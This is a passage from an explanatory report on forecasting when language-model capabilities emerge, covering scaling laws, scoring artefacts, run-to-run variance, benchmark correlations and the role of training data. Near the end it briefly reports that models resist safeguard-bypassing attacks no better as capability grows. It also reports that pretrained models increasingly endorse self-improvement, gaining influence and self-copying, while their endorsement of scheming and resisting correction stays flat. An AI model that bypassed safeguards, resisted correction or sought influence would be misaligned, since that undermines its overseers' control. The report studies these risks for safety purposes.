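- MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves had different shapes and different amounts of noise.
- BoolQ scores showed no trend in the second study, because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Over the first study's wider range, a trend appeared.

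Lourie and colleagues left Social IQa out of their analysis because the testing software used in the first study had contained wrong answers.

Krajewski and colleagues reported small errors under quite different conditions, so their results may not conflict with these findings. They excluded runs that scored close to chance, which removes the flat stretch before a breakthrough. They also forecast over less than one order of magnitude in compute and kept the data mixture fixed. Gadre and colleagues trained models on three corpora, and their smallest models were too small for many of the tasks.

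A developer can therefore expect a decent forecast over a several-fold increase in compute if the training recipe stays fixed and the small models already show some of the ability. Steering is harder because the developer has to forecast whichever capability matters, even if it scales badly, and early enough to act. The intervention may also be a change to the training data, in which case the recipe is no longer fixed.

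### Multiple-choice scores depend on the wrong answers

Many of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and Schaeffer and colleagues attributed part of the difficulty in forecasting to how researchers score them. They compared models from five families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve benchmarks, using many checkpoints saved partway through training.

To score a multiple-choice question, researchers first take the probability the model assigns to the text of each option, out of everything it could write next. They then ignore all other continuations and rescale the options' probabilities to add up to 1. Finally, they take the most probable option as the model's answer and mark it right or wrong.

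For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, that share fell to about 40%, and marking the answers right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

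The rescaling weakens the link to compute because it makes the result depend on the wrong options too. In the invented example below, two models answer the same question. The probabilities shown are rescaled.

| | Correct option | Strongest rival | Third option | Fourth option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Wrong |
| Larger model | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.21 | Right |

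The larger model assigns no more probability to the correct option than the smaller one does, yet it scores 1 on this question instead of 0. Conversely, if the probability of the correct option rose from 0.30 to 0.40 while its rival's rose from 0.35 to 0.45, the model would have improved but would still score 0. Even a perfect forecast of the correct option's probability would not be enough to predict either score. This may explain part of the error in two-stage predictions, which typically convert the loss on the correct answer into accuracy.

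Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such accidents don't cancel out over thousands of questions. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of the two was close in probability to the correct option, and nothing guarantees an opposite change on some other question. Adding more questions of the same kind therefore won't necessarily help. Their argument doesn't rule out a good forecast of the average, and Bhagia and colleagues forecast average accuracy on MMLU to within a point.

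A smoother score doesn't solve the problem either. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so it changes gradually, but it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found it encouraging that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together with compute. However, for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and they left open whether anyone could forecast it well enough.

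### Scoring artefacts and loss thresholds

Scores can jump abruptly on tasks where a model writes out its own answer, even though no listed options compete with the right one. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They argued that nobody could therefore predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

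In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered another explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts their argument that the jumps may come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that smoother measures of the same models improve steadily. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model has a 0.80 probability of getting each token right, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with a probability of 0.80^10, or about 0.11. At 0.95 per token, that probability is 0.60. An increase of less than a fifth in accuracy per token therefore raises the score more than fivefold.

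Small tests make the jump look even sharper. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, the model would get about one answer in 1,000 right, so it would usually score zero on a test of 200 questions. Where this explanation holds, researchers can easily fix the problem by recording the probability of each token or sampling many more attempts. OpenAI relied on repeated attempts in its forecast for GPT-4 for much the same reason.

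The jump in the score may still matter. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that in many practical and policy settings the measure of interest is all-or-nothing. For example, a program written to break into a computer system either works or fails, and one with 95% of its tokens right may be useless. A developer would want to forecast the smooth measure first and then convert that forecast into the chance of complete success.

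There is also evidence that some thresholds remain under smoother scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on one fixed mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks and compared the scores with pretraining loss. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size or how long they had trained.

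Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start. Scores on the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval and a Chinese translation of GSM8K) stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them remained close to chance on these four.

To check for a scoring artefact, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with smooth measures. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options a probability of 0.25. The models' guesses were becoming less confident without getting better at identifying the correct answers.

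This is fairly strong evidence against a pure scoring artefact on the two exam benchmarks, but it is weaker for the two mathematics benchmarks, which the published check with smooth measures did not include. Models may also have to learn the multiple-choice format first, but that can't be the full explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that RACE differs because it is easier, since its questions come with a passage that contains the information needed to answer them.

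If an ability has a loss threshold, such as 2.2, the standard loss law can predict when a model will reach it. But forecasters can't determine the threshold from the scores of models that haven't reached it, because those scores are all at chance. The value 2.2 also applies only to models that share this corpus and tokenizer. All four benchmarks had about the same threshold, so the amount of training would not have determined which ability started to appear first.

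### Variation between training runs

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. Results vary somewhat between models of the same size because training starts from random parameter values and uses the data in a random order, both set by a number called the random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues that jumps in a score often come from this randomness.

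In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a general method and those that mostly failed. A researcher who trained only one model per size could see a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on which group each model fell into by chance.

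The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped once successes outnumbered failures. There was also a real minimum size. Highly successful runs first appeared in models with three layers, which was still smaller than the size at which a typical run succeeded. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a smooth measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the runs still fell into two groups.

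Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last part of the network with random values and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, one group of runs scored near 0% on MMLU because the models didn't give answers in the required format, and another group scored 25% (chance level) or more. A model three times larger, trained on the same mixture, consistently reached about chance level or better.

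The loss on MMLU answers also fell into groups, but the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 runs. A developer watching only the training loss could not tell which runs had acquired the ability.

This experiment is a rough imitation of pretraining, and the two groups differ mainly in whether the model learned the answer format. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines complete pretraining runs, comparing ten seeds at each size of the Pythia models. Some of the smaller models never learned a simple repetition task. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models at each of these sizes learned it. The ability appeared at different points in training for different seeds, though on average earlier in larger models. These models are tiny by current standards, and it is unclear how much the timing of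 a complex ability would vary between runs of a very large model.

If runs of the same size vary much in which abilities they show, a model ladder with one run per size is a poor way to detect those abilities. Suppose an ability appears in 30% of runs at some size. A single run misses it 70% of the time, and five runs all miss it 17% of the time. The order in which two abilities appear would then depend partly on chance, and a forecaster could at most give a probability that one comes before the other.

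### Fine-tuning small models to reveal an approaching ability

A small model that scores at chance may still differ from a weaker one in ways the test doesn't show. Snell and colleagues bring out the difference with fine-tuning, which here means extra training on examples of one task. After fine-tuning, a model's score begins to rise at a higher pretraining loss than it would otherwise, so weaker models show some of the ability. More examples move the starting point further. Snell and colleagues describe the score with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

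Score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score of a model without the ability, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which the bend occurs. They then let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C differ by task. The researchers fine-tune many weak checkpoints on different amounts of data and fit the two formulas together. They then reduce D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the forecast of where the ability will appear in models without fine-tuning.

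The researchers fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from the open OpenLLaMA series and checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the strongest 3-billion-parameter checkpoints to test how early the method could have worked. On MMLU, it still worked using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. If the compute in a developer's largest training run grew fourfold each year, the developer would get about a year's warning on MMLU and GSM8K and six or seven months' warning on the other two tasks.

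A forecast counted as correct if it was within 0.1 of the true loss, which is a loose standard. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a compute-optimal model trained on 10^22 FLOP would need about eight times as much compute to lower its loss by 0.1. Losses on different corpora aren't strictly comparable, but this suggests that a forecast could pass the test and still misjudge the compute by more than its claimed lead. In the main test, at least, the errors were well within 0.1.

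In one experiment directly relevant to steering, Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differ only in their training data. Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they predicted that the second version would start to perform above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, and the prediction held for the larger models. This is a single comparison on one benchmark, but it shows that small models can sometimes be used to predict how a change of data will affect when an ability emerges, even if none of them has that ability yet.

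The researchers also tested the method on a harder programming benchmark, APPS, on which every Llama 2 model scored close to zero. They forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. Snell and colleagues say that they don't know why fine-tuning shifts the point at which an ability appears, and that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents perform. They also acknowledge that their fourfold extrapolation is far short of OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4, which concerned problems that small models could already sometimes solve.

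*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) takes a similar approach without the extra training. It gives models hints on each question, so that small models that score zero on the original test get some answers right. It then models how accuracy varies with the amount of help and model size, and uses this to forecast scores on the original test. The paper reports accurate forecasts even when every model used to make them scores zero without hints.

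### What better measurement can cure

Some of these failures have straightforward fixes. Researchers can correct faulty answer keys, test models over a wider range of loss, add questions to small tests, and replace all-or-nothing scores with smoother ones. They can also choose better training settings for their small models, which matters a great deal.

These settings, called hyperparameters, include the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the standard loss law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 16, they still could not estimate one reliably, and with 64 a law was visible but extrapolated poorly. With 256, the law was accurate.

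Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss found, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. A researcher who tries four random combinations at each size would therefore have a 28% chance of finding one this good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The small models then tend to look worse than they should, which distorts the slope of the fitted curve.

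Tuning such small models carefully takes relatively little compute. If the training data grows in step with the model, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. A research group can do the tuning that a small-scale study needs with the compute of a few medium-sized runs.

Even so, the well-tuned laws extrapolated reliably over only about one order of magnitude in model size. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger model sizes, largely because the fits gave different values of E, the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. In small models, the penalties for limited size and data are large, so the results provide little information about E. In very large models, those penalties nearly vanish, so the forecast is little more than an estimate of E.

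This uncertainty can change a design decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of a network that differed in where they placed the normalization layers. When they fitted a separate E for each version, the one that was worse at every tested size appeared to overtake the other eventually. When they assumed the same E for both, it never caught up. They therefore advise comparing designs close to the tested sizes rather than extrapolating far beyond them.

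Better measurement helps less with the other failures. Repeated small runs can show how often an ability appears at a given size, but a developer usually trains the target model only once and gets one outcome. Ordinary test scores can't locate a threshold that no small model has reached, and fine-tuning has extended the range of prediction by a factor of about four at most. For multiple-choice tests, a developer can precisely measure the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers, but nobody has shown that those probabilities follow a scaling law.

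Lourie and colleagues' method is also limited as a tool for steering because it forecasts loss and treats lower loss as a sign of greater ability, which is reasonable only while the training data stays the same. They therefore recommend the method for research on model design and leave changes to the data as an open problem.

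## Whether capabilities rise together across models

Model ladders provide little evidence about whether a developer could raise one ability without another, because every model in a ladder has the same training recipe. Public models vary more in their data, design and compute, and researchers have tested many of them on the same benchmarks. An observational scaling law is one fitted to existing models like these. If some of them were much better at one ability than their overall performance would suggest, that would be early evidence that developers can improve capabilities separately.

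### Forecasting from public models

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) builds scaling laws from about 100 public models without training any new ones. A model family is a set of models with the same recipe in several sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Most families have only three to five sizes, which is too few to fit a reliable curve. Pooling the families doesn't work either if compute is the only input, because one family may gain far more ability from 10^23 FLOP than another.

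Ruan and colleagues therefore related compute to a few measures of general ability, and those measures to the task score. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability, and applied principal component analysis to them. The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation among the models. The second accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

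The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly to programming. Together the three accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the components rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ log C + ν

S is a model's position on the components, and θ and ν differ by family. For the first component, the line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family, including families trained mainly on code. A second formula converts S into the score Y on a harder task:

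Y = h / (1 + e^(−(β·S + α)))

Here β contains one weight for each component, α is a constant, and h is the highest attainable score, usually 1. These values are the same for all model families, so the fit uses data from every model.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and forecast the scores of the other 30. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that amount because many models under the original limit already scored almost perfectly. The forecasts were much more accurate than those based on compute alone. With so many models on the graph, scores that had seemed to jump followed smooth S-shaped curves. The team also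 registered its forecasts in May 2024, and the forecasts remained accurate for 20 models collected by that September, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

The method also forecast the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It based these forecasts on models that scored at least 10% lower. Only the top tenth of models were held out, so the forecasts were tested on very few models. Programming scores had a large weight in the forecasts, but that doesn't establish that training on code would make a model a better agent. The input scores are closely correlated with each other, and the weights only describe which models did well.

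A forecaster using this method needs either the new model's scores on the easier benchmarks or a few smaller models from the same family. The forecaster also has to assume that scores on easy and hard tasks will be related as they were in earlier models. That is reasonable when developers keep training models in similar ways, but a developer who removes one subject from the training data is trying to break the relation between scores on that subject and scores on the rest.

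### How many dimensions benchmark scores have

Other analyses have also found one large component, though its size varies. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports a component that accounts for 71% of the variation among 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks to a single factor.

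The share is only about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch used benchmarks created since 2023, including advanced mathematics, software engineering and computer use. It also found a second component, of borderline statistical significance, on which models score high if they are good at agent tasks and poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch interprets this as a result of Anthropic's deliberate focus on coding agents. Most models lack scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch estimated the missing scores from the models with the most similar scores, which could hide some specialised strengths.

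In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Epoch warns that these correlations depend on which models are included, since models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

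A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of a general part, which all tests share, and a specific part, which is independent for each test. The correlation between two tests is then G²/(G² + s²), where G is the spread (standard deviation) of the general part across models and s is the spread of the specific part. If G is three times s, the correlation is 0.90. If a researcher keeps only models with similar general ability, so that G equals s, the correlation falls to 0.50, even though the specific parts vary as much as before.

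For this reason, a change in the first component over time is hard to interpret. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models specialised in reasoning arrived. New training methods that favour some abilities over others could explain the fall. But the last group contains only four models, and Krakauer calls the result statistically unconfirmed.

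The largest of these studies also found more than one dimension. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores for downloadable models. They settled on a structure with one general factor and a further factor for each benchmark. They also found that gains with scale on one benchmark can coincide with worse performance on another. Many of the entries are modified copies of a few base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,000 independent cases.

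Researchers have not agreed on how many dimensions capability has. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an earlier three-factor analysis of 29 models fell short of the usual standard of fit in social science. The general component is nevertheless large in every analysis, and a forecaster who knows only a model's general level of capability can predict most of its scores fairly well.

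### How the attainable score changes over time

The relation between compute and scores also shifts as developers change their methods. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured this shift with about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. They asked how high a model with a given amount of pretraining compute can score after post-training. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with that much compute exceed. They used this percentile instead of the maximum because a few models have unusually high scores.

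To check whether the curves hold over time, they divided the leaderboard's models into four consecutive periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted a curve to each period and tested it on the next. The table gives the attainable scores at 10^24 FLOP and the results of this test.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Did the curve hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|---|
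| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 56.3% | Yes |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 82.8% | Less well |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | No, newer models exceeded it |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, it was much further off. In a related analysis that included newer models, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. At that size, the attainable mathematics score therefore went from below the knowledge score to far above it. Which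 of the two scores passes 50% first depends on when and how developers train the model, as well as on its size.

Some of this improvement came from extra compute, because developers can train a model of fixed size on more data. When Zhang and colleagues compared models by compute, the mathematics curve had risen mainly at the high end. Post-training is another likely cause, because pretrained models without it already scored close to the attainable level on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. Zhang and colleagues also found that only the first component of the scores clearly rose with compute, although the top three accounted for about 95% of the variation. If that is right, more compute raises general ability, and differences in specialisation come from other choices.

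Newer models may also have had more practice at the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. This differs from contamination, in which a model has seen the actual test questions. Even if it has never seen the test, a model that has practised thousands of similar competition problems has an advantage over an older model that has only read about mathematics. Zhang and colleagues cite *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) for the findings that training on such tasks can make scores look more predictable and that it distorts comparisons between older and newer models.

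Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing scores on two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and the AIME 2025 competition. Only models released after the competition could have trained on its questions. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This is some evidence against heavy contamination, but it doesn't rule out training on the test task, which would raise both scores together.

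For steering, practice of this kind is both a confound and a possible tool. Developers can use it to raise one test score well above the trend, but it is unclear how much of the gain carries over to mathematical problems unlike those in the test.

### Which safety measures track general capability

A developer who wants protective abilities to arrive first needs to know which ones will improve anyway as models get better. Ren and colleagues calculated rank correlations between models' scores on safety benchmarks and a capabilities score, the first principal component of the models' scores on the twelve ordinary benchmarks. They reversed some of the safety measures so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They also calculated correlations with training compute for the 21 chat models whose compute they could estimate.

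| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Gives helpful answers in conversation | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| GCG attacks | Resists prompts optimised to bypass safeguards | −0.28 | −0.09 |
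| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harming others' wellbeing in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

About half of the benchmarks in the study largely tracked general capability. Ren and colleagues argue that companies can present better scores on these benchmarks as progress in safety when they have only built a more capable model. They suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to follow capability more closely than tests of how a model tends to behave, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring.

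The results for WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, matter most for steering. Hazardous knowledge rose with general capability about as closely as moral knowledge did, so a developer who trains a stronger model in the usual way should expect it to have more of both. Resistance to attacks that bypass safeguards did not improve with capability, so developers probably have to work on it separately.

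These correlations come from 26 chat models ranging from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters, and such a wide range raises correlations, as in the calculation above. The correlations also can't show whether hazardous knowledge can be removed. If every developer removed the same proportion of it, the ranking of the models and the correlation could both stay the same. Ren and colleagues regard WMDP as a way to measure how well developers suppress such knowledge.

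### Which gaps close as training grows

Comparisons among public models mix the effect of scale with other differences between developers. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, avoided this by training 255 models themselves, 85 on each of three corpora. CommonPile contains openly licensed text, including a lot of academic and legal writing. DCLM is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC combines web text with machine-written paraphrases. They trained models of several sizes at each compute budget, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, and used the best balance of model size and data for each.

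A relative scaling law describes how the ratio of two errors changes with compute:

G(F) = γF^Δβ

G is the error in the domain of interest divided by the error in a reference domain, F is training compute, and γ sets the initial gap. Δβ is the reference domain's rate of improvement minus that of the domain of interest, so the domain of interest catches up if Δβ is negative and the gap widens if it is positive.

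The first test compared groups of MMLU subjects, with science and mathematics as the reference. The table shows how much higher the loss was in each of the other groups.

| Corpus | Compute | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 10^18 FLOP | 29% | 16% | 19% |
| CommonPile | 10^20 FLOP | Within 5% | Within 5% | Within 5% |
| DCLM | 10^18 FLOP | 21% | 8% | 4% |
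| DCLM | 10^20 FLOP | 12% | 2% | None |
| Nemotron-CC | 10^18 FLOP | 21% | 9% | 8% |
| Nemotron-CC | 10^20 FLOP | 4% | None | None |

All the gaps narrowed whichever corpus the models were trained on, but the corpus affected how fast. The humanities gap narrowed most slowly on DCLM. Held and colleagues attribute the differences to what the corpora contain, since web text has little good legal and philosophical writing.

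Measuring an intervention only in small models can therefore be misleading. If the humanities gap on CommonPile went from 29% to exactly 5%, Δβ would be about −0.045, and each tenfold increase in compute would lower the ratio by about 10%. The gap would vanish at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a two-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. Beyond that point, the formula predicts that the humanities overtake science. This is probably an artefact, because the formula leaves out the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, and that loss may differ between subjects.

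The second test used writing from countries where English is widely spoken, with American English as the reference. Models improved on every variety, but at different rates. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gap between Canadian and American English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. The gap with American English widened by 0.5 to 0.9 points for Sri Lankan English and 0.3 to 0.8 points for Nigerian English, and hardly changed for Singapore English. Varieties with more English speakers online improved faster, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten national collections. On DCLM, the curves for Canada and Sri Lanka crossed at 3 × 10^19 FLOP, so a ranking based on the smallest models would have been wrong for the largest.

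Held and colleagues also varied model size and data separately. Increasing model size while holding the amount of text fixed produced the same shifts between varieties, but adding text while holding model size fixed improved all varieties about equally. So the balance between size and data may slightly affect selectivity, even though Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same best balance for code and web text. The shifts are so small that adjusting this balance would be a weak way to steer development.

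In the third test, on risk-related behaviours, Held and colleagues used 154 sets of questions from Anthropic to measure the average probability that a model gives to the answer expressing a risky tendency. As compute grew, models became more likely to endorse self-improvement, gaining influence and copying themselves. Endorsement of scheming and of resisting correction stayed flat or fell. The steepest fall was 0.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, which adds up to less than one point over the whole range of compute.

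These figures measure which statements a pretrained model assigns high probability to, which is very different from measuring what it would do as an agent. The largest models were also trained with only about 1/6,000 of Chinchilla's compute and had no post-training. Still, the result shows that risk-related measures don't all rise or fall together as models scale, even when the training data is fixed.

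### Why correlated capabilities may still be separable

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

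Suppose, as an example of the contingent world, that a model's knowledge of chemistry depends only on how much chemistry text it reads, and its knowledge of law only on how much legal text it reads. Four developers use corpora of 1, 2, 5 and 10 trillion tokens, each with 1% chemistry and 1% law. Tests of chemistry and law would rank the four models in the same order, giving a rank correlation of 1. Yet neither kind of knowledge depends on the other, so a fifth developer could leave out the chemistry text without affecting its model's knowledge of law.

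Real developers resemble these four in some ways. Krakauer points out that language models train on overlapping collections of internet text and that developers optimise for the same known benchmarks. Either could produce correlations without any shared underlying ability. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that nobody has trained them for, to see whether their scores still follow general capability. Outsiders can't easily do this, because they don't know what the models saw in training.

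The evidence so far fits a mixture of the two worlds. Ruan and colleagues' accurate forecasts for model families with very different training data suggest that abilities share something. Claude's profile and the separate rise of mathematics suggest that developers' choices matter too, though Epoch's author takes Claude's profile as only slight evidence for the contingent world. We can't tell from these models how far a developer could push two abilities apart, because their developers were mostly trying to raise both.

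An experiment could settle whether a particular pair of abilities must rise together. Researchers would train two models with the same design and compute, changing only the intervention, and test both on the target ability and many others. They would need several runs of each to rule out chance. A lower score on the dangerous ability would not be enough by itself, because the intervention might have weakened the whole model.

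Observational scaling laws provide a baseline here. Suppose models with a given level of general capability usually score between 57% and 63% on a test of hazardous knowledge. If the altered model keeps that level but scores 35%, the intervention has separated hazardous knowledge from general capability. If its general capability has fallen to a level where 35% is typical, the developer could have got the same result by using less compute. The researchers would also have to repeat the comparison at several scales and after post-training, since an effect that shrinks as fast as the humanities gap did would disappear long before the model reached a useful size. Experiments that add or remove training data come closest to this design.

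## Choosing training data to raise a capability

Few of the changes a developer can make to a training recipe seem to favour one ability over another. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) varied one part of the recipe at a time and found that the training data mattered far more than anything else tested.

### Data sets the path, compute the distance along it

For each recipe, the team collected 200 to 800 checkpoints and compared two losses for each one, the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The points follow a curve:

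L_task = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

E_text and E_task are the lowest losses that a model trained on that corpus could reach on the text and on the task. K and κ set the shape of the curve. As training continues, a model moves along the curve towards lower losses on both.

The team then used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test whether models trained with a changed recipe stayed on the same curve. Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually shifted it only slightly, as did replacing the Llama network design with Mamba, which processes text in a very different way. Models stayed on the same curve when the team changed model size, the length of text a model reads at once, or optimisation settings such as the learning rate.

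The table gives losses for models of about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion training tokens. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, and C4 consists of cleaned general web pages. The Pile is a varied collection that includes scientific papers and code, used here without its copyrighted parts. The general-text column gives the average loss over five collections.

| Corpus | Design | General text | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA |
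|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 3.94 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.18 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 6.07 | 3.23 | 4.14 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 3.73 |

The models trained on C4 had the lowest losses on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense, but the highest on the science questions in ARC-Easy, where the models trained on FineWeb-Edu did best. The Pile models were best on general text but worse than the FineWeb-Edu models on all three tasks. All six models had nearly the same size and amount of training, so compute can't explain these differences.

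The training data determines how a model's losses on different tasks relate to each other, and compute determines how low those losses get. A developer who adds compute but keeps the same corpus lowers the loss on every task without changing that relation. To reach a given level in science before a given level in common sense, the developer would have to change the data. Du and colleagues' results support this, since their models, all trained on one corpus, scored about the same whenever they had the same loss.

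The evidence covers losses, not benchmark scores. One Mamba model never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss on the correct answers followed the curve closely. The models the team trained to compare corpora were also small, though the team added larger models published by others. Some of those published models deviated from the expected curve, possibly because they used the same parameters to embed tokens and to predict them.

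### How a data-mixing law works

Knowing that data matters doesn't tell a developer which data to use, or how much. A data-mixing law is a formula that predicts loss from the shares of each kind of text in the training data. The best-known one, which Ye and colleagues proposed in *Data Mixing Laws* (2024), is exponential. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, write it in this form:

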